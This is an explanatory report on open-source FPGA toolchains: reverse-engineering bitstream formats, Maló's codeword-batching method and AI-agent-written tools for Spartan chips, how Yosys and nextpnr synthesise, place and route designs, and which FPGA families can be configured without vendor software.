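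The database still has gaps. The manual lists a family of clock connections that its fuzzer cannot solve. It also lists pins on the faster input/output banks as unsupported if they use digitally controlled impedance, which adjusts a pin's electrical resistance to match the circuit board. But contributors have kept extending the database, including the group openXC7, which added Project X-Ray support for GTX transceivers, the hard blocks that handle high-speed serial links.

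The fuzzers run only with Vivado 2017.2, so anyone who wants to extend the database needs a copy of a nine-year-old release. People who only want to use the database can download it and do without Vivado. The effort of reverse engineering therefore does little to protect a format in the long run, because one group does the work once and everyone else copies the result. The reverse-engineering programs in prjcombine, another open collection of bit databases, are almost undocumented because they are the sort of code that "only has to work once". The vendor can change the format only in its next chip family, because the meaning of each bit in the chips it has already sold depends on the wiring of the silicon.

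### Academic research

Universities have contributed less than one might expect. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed two decades of hardware reverse engineering and found 187 peer-reviewed papers, 23 of them on FPGAs. They tabulate sixteen studies of bitstream formats. Fourteen cover AMD chips (including those sold under the Xilinx name), and one covers Intel FPGAs.

Ten of the sixteen studies report or imply an accuracy of 100%, but most of them tested only tiny designs. One used a 3-bit adder, another used a single full adder, and a third changed the contents of eight LUTs. A 3-bit adder uses a handful of LUTs and a few dozen switches on a chip that has millions, so a database could pass this test and be wrong about nearly everything else. Some studies tested more of the chip. *Bitfiltrator*, for example, tested every LUT and memory block, though it did not attempt routing.

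Proving that a database is complete is hard. The vendor publishes no list of all the features a bitstream can control, so nobody outside the company can calculate what fraction of them a database contains. Karadağ and colleagues propose testing each database on bitstreams of varying complexity and agreeing on a measure of coverage that accounts for the importance of each part. Hard blocks are a particular problem, because a block for a standard such as PCI Express has many settings that ordinary designs do not change.

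The vendor software used in these studies also limits how far their findings apply to current chips. Eight of the sixteen used ISE, the design suite that Xilinx stopped developing in 2013, and six of those eight appeared in 2019 or later. ISE often lets a researcher control a single element in isolation, but Vivado does not. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that many published methods therefore fail on current devices, especially for routing. They recommend returning to the older approach of correlating bits with features across many designs, which is roughly what Project X-Ray does.

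Few of the academic results are of practical use to others. Only two of the FPGA publications came with a reference implementation. According to the survey, IceStorm and X-Ray are the only available and usable tools for recovering a circuit from an arbitrary bitstream, and neither is quite complete.

### Codeword batching on the Spartan-3E and Spartan-6

The newest case combines ISE's fine control with AI coding agents. In November 2026, Pedro Maló of NOVA University Lisbon published *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6*, which describes open tools for two chip families that many university teaching boards still use. Only ISE supports these chips, and it does not run on macOS. Maló wanted students to be able to program the boards from a web browser.

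ISE has a documented text format, XDL, in which a user can specify every element and switch in a finished design. Maló's scripts edit the text, have ISE convert it and write the bitstream, and compare the results. The scripts can name a particular switch directly, so they do not need to find a design that makes the router choose it. Maló did not decompile any Xilinx program.

The method that made the work affordable is codeword batching. It relies on the fact that features on these chips combine by a logical OR: with a few exceptions, a bit is 1 if any active feature sets it. Each switch in a routed design gets a codeword, a row of 0s and 1s that says in which builds the switch stays and in which the script deletes it. Suppose there are six builds and every codeword has exactly three 1s. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such codewords, enough for 20 switches. Four of them look like this:

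| Switch | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 | Build 4 | Build 5 | Build 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher then compares each bit across the six bitstream files. A bit that is 1 only in builds 1, 2 and 4 belongs to switch B. This method takes six builds instead of twenty.

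Ordinary binary numbering would need even fewer builds, since five can number 31 switches, but it fails when two switches share a bit. If switches 3 (00011) and 5 (00101) both set a bit, the bit follows the pattern 00111, and the researcher would wrongly assign it to switch 7. When every codeword has exactly three 1s, combining any two different codewords gives at least four 1s, so a shared bit can't be mistaken for one set by a single switch.

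The time saved increases with the size of the design. Maló measured all 4,072 switches of a course design with 20 variants, which are enough, since there are 4,845 codewords with four 1s in 20 places. An ISE run took about a minute on the Apple computer he used, so the 20 variants took about 20 minutes, whereas 4,072 separate builds would have taken almost three days.

Repetition between tiles helped even more. The XC3S250E, one of the smaller Spartan-3E chips, has about 2.1 million switches but only 85 types of tile. A set of one tile of each type contains 64,329 switches, about 3% of the total. After the routing stage, Maló had found the bits for 59,177 of these, or 92%.

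The whole Spartan-3E database took about 7,000 ISE runs, or roughly five days of computer time. The larger stages were these:

| What the runs measured | ISE runs (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Routing switches and pins | 185 |
| Memory blocks, multipliers, clock managers and clock wiring | 1,780 |
| Three other sizes of Spartan-3E | 2,250 |
| Remaining clock-manager settings, side clock buffers and input/output registers | 2,000 |

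Routing has by far the most bits but needed the fewest runs, because its switches are alike and can share a batch. Hard blocks needed more runs because they have many individual settings. For larger chips, the work probably depends more on the number of different features than on the number of LUTs.

The rule about repeated tiles did not hold for the delay settings on the input pins. When Maló tested random settings, only about 60% of the test designs matched ISE's output, so he had to measure the delay of every pin separately, which took another 970 designs.

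### Checking the result against ISE

A wrong bit can break a circuit, and it can also make two outputs drive the same wire and cause a short circuit on a student's board, according to *Silinx* (Maló, 2026), a companion paper on the teaching platform. The open tools therefore leave out every switch whose bits Maló has not measured. If a design needs some other unmeasured feature, the program returns an error instead of a bitstream.

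To test the database, Maló's software places and routes a design and writes a bitstream for it, then ISE writes its own bitstream from the same placed and routed design. The two files must be identical byte for byte, and ISE's design rule check must report no errors or warnings. Both tests passed for the course examples on four Spartan-3E and two Spartan-6 chips, for special tests of memory blocks, multipliers and clock managers, and for the designs he checked from a larger collection. Maló also confirmed that ISE's design rule check can detect faults by running it on a design with all its routing deleted, for which it reported 372 errors. Bitstreams made without any Xilinx software ran on a Basys2 teaching board.

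This is far stronger evidence than a 3-bit adder, but a byte-for-byte match covers only the features in the test designs, and Maló states that some clock settings on the Spartan-6 are missing. The design rule check also does not detect a LUT that computes the wrong function, so he simulates the finished design against the original netlist too.

A correct bitstream can still contain a slow or large circuit. To measure quality, Maló collected 67 open-source designs, including small processors, encryption circuits and standard benchmarks, and built them for the largest of his Spartan-3E chips. The open flow uses Yosys for synthesis and nextpnr for place and route. ISE could build 45 of the designs at all three of its matching optimisation settings. Its synthesis program could not read 15 of the others, mostly because they use newer features of Verilog and VHDL, and it rejected the pin constraints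 of the remaining seven.

The averages below compare the open flow with ISE. A slice is a small group of LUTs and flip-flops.

| | Area goal | Speed goal | Fast goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 15% fewer | 21% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Critical path | 14% shorter | 8% shorter | 12% longer |
| Designs at least as fast as ISE's | 29 of 39 | 28 of 40 | 10 of 39 |
| Time to build | 80% less | 11% less | 84% less |

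"Area" is meant to produce a small circuit, "Speed" a fast one and "Fast" a quick build. The build times are only roughly comparable because the two flows ran on different machines.

The open flow loses at the Fast goal because it makes only one placement and uses a mapping that favours small circuits, which can make a signal pass through a long chain of LUTs. In one benchmark, epfl-max, the critical path crosses 57 levels of logic and takes 68.2 nanoseconds, compared with 17 levels and 25.7 nanoseconds from ISE. A later release of the open tools spends more effort on such deep designs, but Maló's measurements do not include it.

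Results vary widely between circuits. At the Area goal, a 128-bit adder takes 15.0 nanoseconds with the open tools and 113.3 with ISE, because ISE doesn't use the chip's dedicated wiring for addition. The open tools need about twice as many slices as ISE for itc99-b05, a small control circuit, at every goal. When the open tools produce a slower circuit at the Speed goal, the extra delay comes from the routing.

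The comparison covers one chip and one vendor tool, ISE, which has not changed since 2013, so an open flow that beats it might still do worse than current commercial software. The open flow also has a lot of room for improvement, since its circuits for a set of standard benchmarks are on average 1.82 times as large as the best known solutions, which other researchers found with long optimisation runs.

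### How much the AI agents lowered the cost

Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code for the whole project. Maló set the direction, filed the issues, tried the software on the boards and reviewed the changes. Several Claude Code sessions worked in parallel on separate issues, while another coordinated how their work was merged. Between 6 October and 8 November 2026 the main branch received 2,326 commits, about 70 a day, and the project published 50 releases. Besides the bit databases and the tools that use them, those figures also include an editor, a circuit simulator and an emulator of the teaching boards. The agents also wrote a complete place-and-route program, which Maló replaced with nextpnr within a few weeks.

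A full set of tools after a month is a remarkable output for one academic. It is hard to say how much of it is due to AI, because nobody has repeated the project without the agents. Maló is an expert who knew which experiments to ask for, Xilinx had already published the outer structure of the files, and IceStorm and X-Ray had shown how to work out the rest. The project needed few ISE runs because of codeword batching and the regularity of the chips, both of which a human programmer could have exploited.

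The agents clearly replaced programming labour, which reverse engineering needs a lot of. X-Ray's 78 fuzzers are mostly small programs for particular parts of the chip. Maló argues that ISE was ideal for supervising this kind of work because a bitstream either matches ISE's or does not, so an agent cannot pass off a mismatch as correct.

The result does not carry over directly to newer Xilinx chips. Both Spartan families are old, and Vivado has nothing that gives a researcher as much control as XDL. Codeword batching depends on deleting chosen switches from a finished design and still getting a bitstream, even though most of the variants are not working circuits. On a newer chip, the agents would probably have to use large numbers of random designs, as X-Ray did, and decode more hard blocks with more settings. They could still write the fuzzers quickly and check their answers against Vivado's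 bitstreams. Maló's work is good evidence that it is now practical for one expert to work out an old format, but weaker evidence of how much work a new one would take.

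## How do Yosys and nextpnr turn a description into a configured FPGA?

With a bit database, a program can set any documented LUT or switch on an FPGA. It still has to work out which ones to set for a particular circuit. Yosys does the synthesis and nextpnr does the place and route, and a small design is enough to follow both from start to finish. This one is an 8-bit counter whose highest bit drives an LED:

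```
always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)
  if (reset) count <= 0;
  else count <= count + 1;
assign led = count[7];
```

The count goes up by 1 on each rising clock edge and returns to 0 after 255, or as soon as the reset signal goes high. The LED switches on and off once every 256 clock cycles. With a 12 MHz clock, that is about 47,000 times a second, so the LED would look dim. A visible blink needs a counter of about 24 bits, but an 8-bit counter is easier to follow.

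The manual for nextpnr builds a similar example for the iCE40 with four commands. `yosys` writes the netlist, `nextpnr-ice40` places and routes it, `icepack` makes the binary bitstream, and `iceprog` sends that to the board. None of the four programs checks for a licence key. The counter changes form along the way:

| After this step | The counter consists of |
|---|---|
| Parsing | a syntax tree |
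| Elaboration | an adder, and an if statement that is not yet a circuit |
| Conversion to registers | a 32-bit adder and an 8-bit register |
| Width reduction | an 8-bit adder and an 8-bit register |
| Mapping to the iCE40 | 8 LUTs, 8 flip-flops and 6 carry cells |
| Packing | 8 pairs of a LUT and a flip-flop, linked by a carry chain |
| Place and route | the same cells, with positions and routing switches |

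### From text to generic blocks

Yosys first parses the Verilog into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the text. It then elaborates the design, filling in parameters and working out the width of every signal. YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a walkthrough of the iCE40 script, uses a memory buffer much like this one, with two address counters. The source code leaves their maximum value as a parameter, and Yosys must fill in 256 before it can calculate that each counter needs eight bits.

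Elaboration also turns `count + 1` into a generic adder. In another step, Yosys replaces the if statement with registers and multiplexers (circuits that pass on one of several inputs). The LED counter needs only a register with a reset input, which stores the adder's output at each clock edge.

The first version of the circuit is wasteful. Verilog treats a plain 1 as a 32-bit number, so Yosys starts with a 32-bit adder for an 8-bit count. In YosysHQ's log, the width-reduction step removes 31 of the 32 bits from the constant and 24 of the 32 from the sum. Yosys also merges the modules into one circuit so it can simplify across their boundaries. The counters in the buffer have an enable signal, so Yosys first builds a multiplexer that chooses between the new count and the old one. It later removes the multiplexer and uses registers with an enable input.

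### Finding the hard blocks

Yosys looks for memories and multipliers while the design still consists of whole-word operations, because they are hard to recognise once it has broken the design into gates. YosysHQ's buffer stores 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits, which is more than the 1,280 flip-flops in the 1K iCE40's logic tiles can hold. Yosys detects that the design reads and writes an array by address, and collects these operations into a single memory cell. The buffer then fits in one of the chip's memory blocks, each of which holds 4,096 bits.

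On the iCE40, Yosys uses hard multipliers only when run with the `-dsp` option, and even then it builds products narrower than 11 bits from LUTs. When it uses a multiplier block, it tries to move neighbouring registers and an adder that follows the multiplication into the block.

The LED counter needs neither, but it uses the chip's carry wiring. When a circuit adds 1 to a binary number, each bit flips only if all the lower bits are 1. The counter's highest bit depends on the seven below it, which is too many inputs for one iCE40 LUT. Instead, a fast dedicated wire passes the carry from each bit to the next. Bit 0 always flips, and the carry into bit 1 is bit 0 itself. The other six bits each take their carry from a carry cell, so the netlist contains six carry cells.

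### Mapping to lookup tables

Yosys breaks the rest of the design into gates and passes them to ABC, a logic optimiser from the University of California, Berkeley. ABC looks for groups of gates that together have no more inputs than a LUT, because one LUT can replace any such group. For example, the three gates in (a AND b) OR (c AND d) have four inputs in total, so they fit into a single iCE40 LUT. A gate can belong to many groups, so ABC picks a set of groups that covers the whole circuit, balancing the number of LUTs against how many of them a signal passes through in a row.

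Many chips can also combine LUTs into larger tables. A Xilinx 7-series LUT has six inputs and 64 entries, but a function of eight inputs needs a table of 256 entries. Shah and colleagues print the rule Yosys uses to split such a table. The rule first divides the table in half according to the highest input, and a dedicated multiplexer on the chip chooses between the halves. The same rule then divides each 7-input half, which gives four 6-input LUTs and three multiplexers in total. If the inputs form the number 200 (11001000 in binary), the first two digits select the fourth LUT and the other six select its entry number 8.

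This rule is itself a short piece of Verilog. A developer who wants Yosys to support another chip can therefore write new mapping rules and leave most of the program unchanged. YosysHQ's ECP5 test and its counterparts for Xilinx, Gowin and Analog Devices chips run the same 8-bit counter through different sets of rules. Each test checks that the mapped circuit still behaves like the original, and then counts the cells:

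| Chip family | Flip-flops | Arithmetic cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 | 8 | 6 carry cells | 8 LUTs |
| Lattice ECP5 | 8 | 4 two-bit adders | 1 LUT |
| Xilinx | 8 | 7 carry multiplexers and 8 XOR gates | 1 inverter, 1 clock buffer |
| Gowin | 8 | 8 one-bit arithmetic units | 1 LUT |
| Analog Devices | 8 | 2 four-bit carry cells and 1 to start the chain | 1 LUT |

The quality of the result depends heavily on these rules. With the standard Yosys mapping for the Spartan-3E, one of Maló's course designs needed 886 LUTs, compared with 309 from ISE. After Maló improved the mapping, the design needed 278.

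### Packing and placement

nextpnr starts by packing, which means merging elements that belong in the same physical cell. In an iCE40, a LUT sits next to a flip-flop, so nextpnr merges each of the counter's LUTs with the flip-flop it feeds. The carry wire runs only between adjacent cells, and nextpnr has to keep the chain in order and move it as a unit. The counter fills one or two of the 160 logic tiles on a 1K chip.

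Larger designs have thousands of cells to arrange. nextpnr scores an arrangement partly by wire length, which it estimates before routing. For each signal, it adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the connected cells.

One of nextpnr's two placers uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random arrangement and repeatedly moves a cell to another position, swapping it with any cell already there. The cost of an arrangement combines wire length with the delay of important connections. If a move lowers the cost, nextpnr keeps it. If a move raises the cost by Δ, nextpnr keeps it with probability

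P = e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. At T = 0.01, a move that makes the cost 1% worse has a 37% chance of surviving. At T = 0.002, its chance is 0.7%. Early bad moves are useful because they let the placer leave an arrangement that no single swap can improve, even though a much better one exists.

nextpnr adjusts the cooling to how many moves it accepts. Above 96% it halves the temperature, because it is accepting almost anything and just shuffling cells. Between 15% and 80% it usually cuts the temperature by only 5% at a time. It also shortens the distance that cells may move as the acceptance rate falls.

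Annealing is slow for large designs because it tests moves one by one. nextpnr's analytic placer, written by Shah (2019), calculates all the positions together. Suppose two cells, at positions A and B, are wired in a chain between pins at positions 0 and 12. The sum of the squared wire lengths is A² + (B − A)² + (12 − B)², which is smallest when 2A = B and 2B = A + 12. Solving these equations gives A = 4 and B = 8. A real design gives thousands of such equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

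Squared lengths penalise long wires too heavily, so the placer divides each connection's weight by its current length and solves the equations again. It also gives connections on slow paths up to eleven times their normal weight.

The equations allow cells to overlap. If A and B were each connected to both pins instead of to each other, both would end up at position 6. So the placer spreads crowded cells apart and searches nearby for a legal position for each one. In the next round it solves the equations again, with an added pull towards those positions. It normally repeats this until the wires in the legal arrangement are less than 25% longer than in the overlapping one, or until five rounds in a row bring no improvement.

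A short round of annealing then refines the result. A newer version of this step in nextpnr runs on several processor threads and has a default temperature of 0.0000001, which is so low that it accepts almost no changes except improvements. For the Spartan chips, Maló started the final annealing at a higher temperature, one of two changes to the placer that affected circuit speed.

### Routing

Once the cells have positions, the router chooses switches to connect them. The counter needs few connections. Each flip-flop's output returns to a LUT input through the local tracks, and the highest bit also goes to the LED's pin. The clock has a dedicated network that reaches every tile.

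nextpnr finds each route with A* search, a standard method for finding short paths through a network. It starts at the source and keeps a list of partial routes. At every step it extends the one with the lowest total of delay so far and estimated delay to the destination. Suppose one partial route has taken 1.0 nanosecond with an estimated 2.0 to go, and another has taken 0.6 with 3.0 to go. A* extends the 1.0-nanosecond route because its expected total is 3.0 rather than 3.6. Without the estimate, the router would spend most of its time exploring wires that lead away from the destination.

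Routing is difficult because two signals can't share a wire, and the shortest routes often overlap. nextpnr's first router, which Claire Wolf wrote in 2018, starts with the connections that have the least time to spare. A later connection can take over an occupied wire, but the search adds a penalty to that route. If the route is still the best, the router removes the old connection and puts it back in the queue. The penalty for a wire grows every time this happens, so connections gradually stop displacing each other from the same few wires.

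nextpnr's second router uses negotiated congestion, a method that lets signals share wires temporarily. The router connects everything, raises the weight of each overused wire so that it is less likely to be chosen, and reroutes the signals that share one. It repeats this until no wire carries more than one signal. A wire's weight is its base weight multiplied by a penalty for current overuse and another for past overuse.

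As a simplified example, suppose signals A and B both use a wire with a cost of 1. A's best detour has a cost of 3, and B's has a cost of 6. If the shared wire's cost doubles after each round, it reaches 4 in the third round. The router then moves A to its detour but leaves B on the wire, because B's detour still has a higher cost. The wire goes to the signal with the higher-cost detour, although the router never compares the two signals directly.

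The router can also choose which input pin of a LUT a signal uses, provided that a later step rearranges the truth table to match. This helps because some pins are faster than others. In one of Maló's first tests with nextpnr, the clock period of a 37-LUT counter fell from 8.43 to 7.15 nanoseconds once nextpnr could choose the pins.

### Timing and the bitstream

After routing, nextpnr adds up the delays along every path between flip-flops. The slowest is called the critical path. In the LED counter, it probably runs from bit 0 through the whole carry chain to bit 7. A critical path of 7.15 nanoseconds allows a clock of about 140 MHz. nextpnr prints the critical path and the maximum frequency, and prints a warning if the design misses its target frequency.

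These calculations need delay figures for the chip, which are separate from the bit database. Shah and colleagues took theirs from Project IceStorm and from Project Trellis, its equivalent for the ECP5. Maló fitted a model to 10,486 connections that ISE had timed, and the model's estimates for 21 clocks were off by 1.4% on average and 4.0% at worst. Underestimated delays could lead an engineer to run a circuit faster than the chip allows.

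The last step is to look up each setting's bits in the database and set them. `nextpnr-ice40` writes the result as a text file, and `icepack` adds the loading commands and checksum. If the open-source tools lack this step, the vendor keeps control over the chip even when they handle all the earlier ones. For example, nextpnr can place and route designs for NanoXplore's NG-Ultra, but the user still needs NanoXplore's own program to create the bitstream.

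### One program for many chips

The placer and router get all their information about a chip by calling a common set of functions, which return facts such as whether a position is free, which switches lead out of a wire, or how long a signal takes to cross a connection. Each chip family has its own code behind these functions. VTR, an older academic toolset, instead reads a description of the chip from an XML file, which suits the hypothetical FPGAs that researchers design. Shah and colleagues chose code because commercial chips have many irregularities, and code lets each family supply its own packing rules or a special routine for clock wires.

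The functions still need data about every wire and switch. For the largest ECP5, a plain list takes 1 GB. Because the tiles repeat, nextpnr can store each distinct pattern once and record where it occurs, which reduces the database to 38 MB. Bigger chips therefore need little extra space. The database for the ECP5 with 85,000 logic elements is only 13% larger than the one for the ECP5 with 25,000.

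At first this compression was specific to the ECP5. nextpnr's *Himbächel* documents a newer framework that makes it available to any large FPGA. The developer writes a Python script that describes the wires, logic elements and switches in each type of tile, assigns a type to every position on the grid, and joins the wires that cross between tiles. The framework then finds the repeated patterns and builds a compact database. nextpnr's developers expect this database to take about 100 MB at most for a chip with a million LUTs, whereas a plain list would take several gigabytes.

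To support the Spartan-3E, Maló used his generator to produce the database from a description of the chip he already had. He could use nextpnr's existing placement and routing algorithms, but he had to write packing and placement rules in C++ for features such as carry chains, multipliers and clock managers.

### The longest route

Users can also replace the algorithms. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with the experiment in which a signal took about 25 microseconds to cross an iCE40. They added 87 lines of code to make nextpnr search for a long route that never used the same wire twice. Finding the longest possible route is a notoriously hard problem, so they settled for the best one the program could find in a given time:

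| Time limit | Measured delay (microseconds) | Share of reachable wires used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 18.47 | 35.8% |
| 30 seconds | 21.21 | 39.1% |
| 5 minutes | 25.21 | 44.5% |
| 50 minutes | 25.42 | 45.1% |

Shah and colleagues suggest that such routes could help to test a chip's wiring while it is in use. The experiment is more interesting as evidence of how much control the user has over routing. A vendor's router looks for fast routes, and customers cannot rewrite it. Xilinx's RapidWright toolkit lets researchers place and route designs with their own code, but Vivado still has to write the bitstream.

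The same freedom would make it hard to enforce a rule through nextpnr. If its developers added a check for forbidden circuits, a user could delete it and rebuild the program, probably by changing far fewer than 87 lines.

### How good are the circuits?

In 2019, Shah and colleagues wrote that they did "not expect to be competitive" with commercial tools. They thought engineers would continue to use vendor software for production and critical designs, and open tools for experiments and unusual projects. They described their router at the time as naïve.

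*FinHardBench* (2026), which tests how well language models design circuits for financial trading, provides some later evidence on speed. It measures clock speed with Yosys and nextpnr on an ECP5. As a check, the researchers also built some of the designs with Vivado for a Kintex UltraScale+, and got results from both flows for 11 of them. The Vivado versions ran 1.7 to 16.4 times as fast. For instance, a reference circuit for calculating average share prices reached 216 MHz on the ECP5 and 981 MHz on the Kintex.

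This is weak evidence about the software, because the Kintex is a much newer and faster chip. The ranking of the designs is more informative, and it was almost the same in both flows, with a correlation of 0.982. One model's version of the share-price circuit, which did a whole division in a single clock cycle, was 73 times slower than the reference with the open tools and 44 times slower with Vivado. An engineer can therefore use the open tools to find out which of two designs is faster, even if the final product will use a Xilinx chip.

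A comparison of the tools themselves requires both to build the same design for the same chip. YosysHQ records one such comparison, for a very small state machine on a Xilinx FPGA. Yosys and Vivado both produced five LUTs and four flip-flops, although one of Yosys's LUTs has six inputs and the corresponding Vivado LUT has three. Maló's comparison with ISE is a much better test, but neither result shows how nextpnr compares with current vendor software on a large design for a 7-series, ECP5 or Gowin chip.

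Someone trying to avoid a rule in the vendor's software only needs a circuit that is good enough. If the open tools produce a slower or larger circuit, the engineer can often lower the clock speed or buy a bigger FPGA. Neither helps if the design needs a chip or hard block that the open tools do not support.

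## Which FPGAs can be configured without vendor software, and which cannot?

Open tools can now configure most of the popular small FPGAs and some fairly large ones from an older Xilinx generation. They cannot configure the newest chips that AMD and Altera (formerly Intel's FPGA business) sell for data centres.

The most convenient list of supported chips comes from nextpnr. *devel/nextpnr* (Bodenmann, 2026), an update that packages version 0.10 for the FreeBSD operating system, lists nine groups of commercial chips and the project that documented each. It labels Intel's Cyclone V, Lattice's MachXO2 and Xilinx's 7-series "experimental". The list omits Versal, Agilex and Stratix, as well as all chips from Efinix and Microchip.

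The labels are only a rough guide to which FPGAs can be configured without vendor software. NanoXplore's NG-Ultra is listed without a warning, but users still need NanoXplore's software to write the bitstream. The 7-series is labelled experimental, but openXC7, a separate group, maintains a complete set of open tools for most of it.

The table shows which FPGAs can be configured without vendor software in 2026. Part sizes come from the manufacturers, and each date is when nextpnr's code for that family last changed, as of mid-June.

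| Family | Documented by | Largest supported part (logic elements / multipliers) | Gaps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 | Project IceStorm | HX8K (7,680 / 0); UP5K (5,280 / 8) | no major block | stable, May 2026 |
| Lattice ECP5 | Project Trellis | ECP5-85 (84,000 / 156) | no major block | stable, April 2026 |
| Lattice Nexus | Project Oxide | LIFCL-40 (39,000 / 56), possibly larger | fast serial blocks uncertain | experimental, April 2026 |
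| Gowin | Project Apicula | GW5A-25 (23,000 / 28); GW5AST-138 (138,000 / 298) in part | high-speed clock wiring on the 138 | active |
| Xilinx 7-series | Project X-Ray, openXC7 | Kintex-7 480T (478,000 / 1,920) | some pin settings; PCIe shown with one lane | active, experimental in nextpnr |
| Xilinx UltraScale+ | Project U-Ray, Project Combine | none | routing and most hard blocks | unfinished |
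| Intel Cyclone V | Mistral | up to 301,000 / 684 in the family | little tested | experimental, April 2026 |
| Cologne Chip GateMate | Project Peppercorn | A2 (40,960 / made from logic elements) | 8-input multiplexers | supported by the maker, June 2026 |
| NanoXplore NG-Ultra | Project Beyond | NG-Ultra (537,000 / 1,344), place and route only | bitstream writer | needs the maker's tool |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because each maker counts logic elements differently. Xilinx gets its figure of 478,000 "logic cells" by multiplying 298,600 six-input LUTs by 1.6. A GateMate element can work as one 8-input tree of small LUTs or as two separate 4-input LUTs, so the A2's size could also be given as 81,920 4-input LUTs.

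The date of the last edit can also mislead. According to nextpnr's change log, the code for ECP5, MachXO2 and Cyclone V was last edited on 19 April, in a single change that improved error messages. This shows that someone maintains the program as a whole, but not that anyone is adding features for those chips.

### Families documented by outsiders

Most of the families in the table can be configured without vendor software because outsiders reverse-engineered their bitstream formats. Lattice's chips were first, and Project Trellis later extended its ECP5 work to the MachXO2.

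Gowin, a Chinese maker of cheap FPGAs, has many hobbyist users. Project Apicula documents its chips with a mixture of fuzzing and reading the data files that come with Gowin's own software. It lists twelve supported boards, but support gets thinner as the chips get larger. On the 138,000-LUT chip, basic clocks work but the high-speed clock lines do not, and on the 60,000-LUT chip only very simple designs work. This is the state of things after a two-year grant for Gowin's GW-5 generation, which ended in April 2026 according to NLnet's *nextpnr for GW-5*. (NLnet is a Dutch foundation that distributes research money from the European Commission.)

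The open tools are easy to use on a well-supported Gowin chip. In *The FPGA Chronicles*, Williams (2026) used a three-line project file to set up a design for a board with a 20,000-LUT chip. He preferred the open tools for checking and simulating Verilog. But he found them hard to use with Gowin's ready-made circuit blocks, which range from clock generators to whole processors, and with its built-in logic analyser, which records signals inside the running chip.

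The 7-series matters most for control because it includes the largest chips with a complete open flow. gatecat (2019) began the flow as an experiment, *nextpnr-xilinx*, which connected nextpnr to Project X-Ray's database. The flow handles LUTs, memory blocks, fast input/output circuits and clock generators, and it can chain the hard multipliers. openXC7 took over the code and now covers the Spartan-7, Artix-7, Zynq-7000 and Kintex-7 lines, up to the Kintex-7 480T.

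Mender's tutorial *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* shows developers who update devices remotely how to build an LED blinker for a Zynq-7020, a 7-series FPGA with an ARM processor on the same chip. They need no Xilinx account or vendor software, and the same source files always produce the same 4-megabyte bitstream.

The tutorial also warns that the design must include a block called PS7, which marks the boundary between the FPGA and the processor. If the designer leaves it out, the open tools build the file without reporting a problem, but loading it from Linux freezes the processor until someone switches the power off and on.

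Faster interfaces have followed. NLnet's *openXC7* describes a grant that paid for work on gigabit transceivers for the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 between June 2023 and April 2025. It says that removing Xilinx's software would let users rule out a backdoor added by the vendor's tool and find new uses for the chips. The project *pcie 7x* connects an Artix-7 to a computer over PCI Express and comes with instructions for building the bitstream with openXC7. It supports a single lane at the two slowest PCIe speeds, a small fraction of the bandwidth a data-centre card uses.

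The largest 7-series chips belong to the Virtex-7 line, which openXC7 does not list. Project Combine (prjcombine), a collection of databases, describes its bitstream data for the whole 7-series, including Virtex-7, as complete, but it has not started collecting timing data or verifying the results. Someone would still have to connect this data to a router and test the bitstreams on real chips.

AMD has promised to support every 7-series chip until at least 2035, so for years customers will still be able to buy FPGAs with a published bitstream format.

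The open-source tools are less useful for Cyclone V. Mistral documents its bitstream format, but the nextpnr project warns that its Cyclone V support has had limited testing and that the interfaces are still changing. An engineer could try a design on the chip but would have little reason to trust the result in a product.

### When the maker chooses open tools

Cologne Chip, a small German company, has made open tools the official way to program its GateMate chips. Its *Toolchain & Downloads* page directs customers to daily builds of Yosys, nextpnr and a program that loads the bitstream. The company now calls its older software the "legacy" toolchain, and the last packages for it date from June 2025.

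Nobody had to reverse-engineer Cologne Chip's GateMate FPGA, but someone still had to write the database and the chip-specific code. YosysHQ's *Project Peppercorn* (2024) did this with code based heavily on Project Trellis, so the earlier reverse-engineering of Lattice chips also made it easier for a different company to support open tools. *Gatemate A2* (martoni, 2026) points out that Cologne Chip added its FPGA to existing open tools instead of rushing out its own.

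Support for the GateMate FPGA's hardware is still incomplete. In the September 2025 talk *GateMate FPGA*, Cologne Chip engineer Urban (2025) told users to switch off multipliers because they were not yet supported, though support was coming soon. The company's current instructions make that setting optional, but users must still disable the 8-input multiplexers.

GateMate has no large hard multipliers. Instead, each logic element can multiply two 2-bit numbers, and neighbouring elements combine to handle longer ones. Multiplying two 18-bit numbers takes a grid of 9 × 9 = 81 elements, so an A2 could hold at most 505 such multipliers, which would leave almost no elements for other logic.

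Cologne Chip's *Power-Efficient FPGAs, Open-Source at Every Step* lists a much larger GateMate chip, the A25, with 512,000 elements, as in mass production, though only as an unpackaged die. The instructions for the open tools offer only the A1 and A2. Extending the tools to the A25 may not take long, because it has exactly 25 times the resources of the A1, and Cologne Chip makes its larger chips by leaving several A1 dies joined when it cuts the wafer.

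QuickLogic has also backed open tools. F4PGA's *Supported Architectures* includes the company's EOS S3, which combines a processor with a small FPGA for handling sensor data.

NanoXplore, which makes radiation-resistant FPGAs for space, shows that a maker can open most of the design flow and still control who uses its chips. Its program Impulse writes the bitstream, so a licence check there would be enough if a government wanted the company to refuse certain users.

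### Open FPGA fabrics

Another approach is to design a new open-source FPGA. A few tools can generate an FPGA's fabric, which is its grid of logic elements and wires, to a user's specifications.

FABulous, which began at the University of Manchester, reads a table listing the type of tile in each position. It then generates the Verilog for the fabric, the model that nextpnr needs to place and route designs on it, and a list of what each configuration bit does. The format needs no reverse engineering because the designer's own software assigned the bits. OpenFPGA, from the University of Utah, does a similar job from an XML description and works with the academic toolset VTR. Zero ASIC, an American start-up, sells ready-designed fabrics that other companies can embed in their chips, and publishes the architecture and bitstream format.

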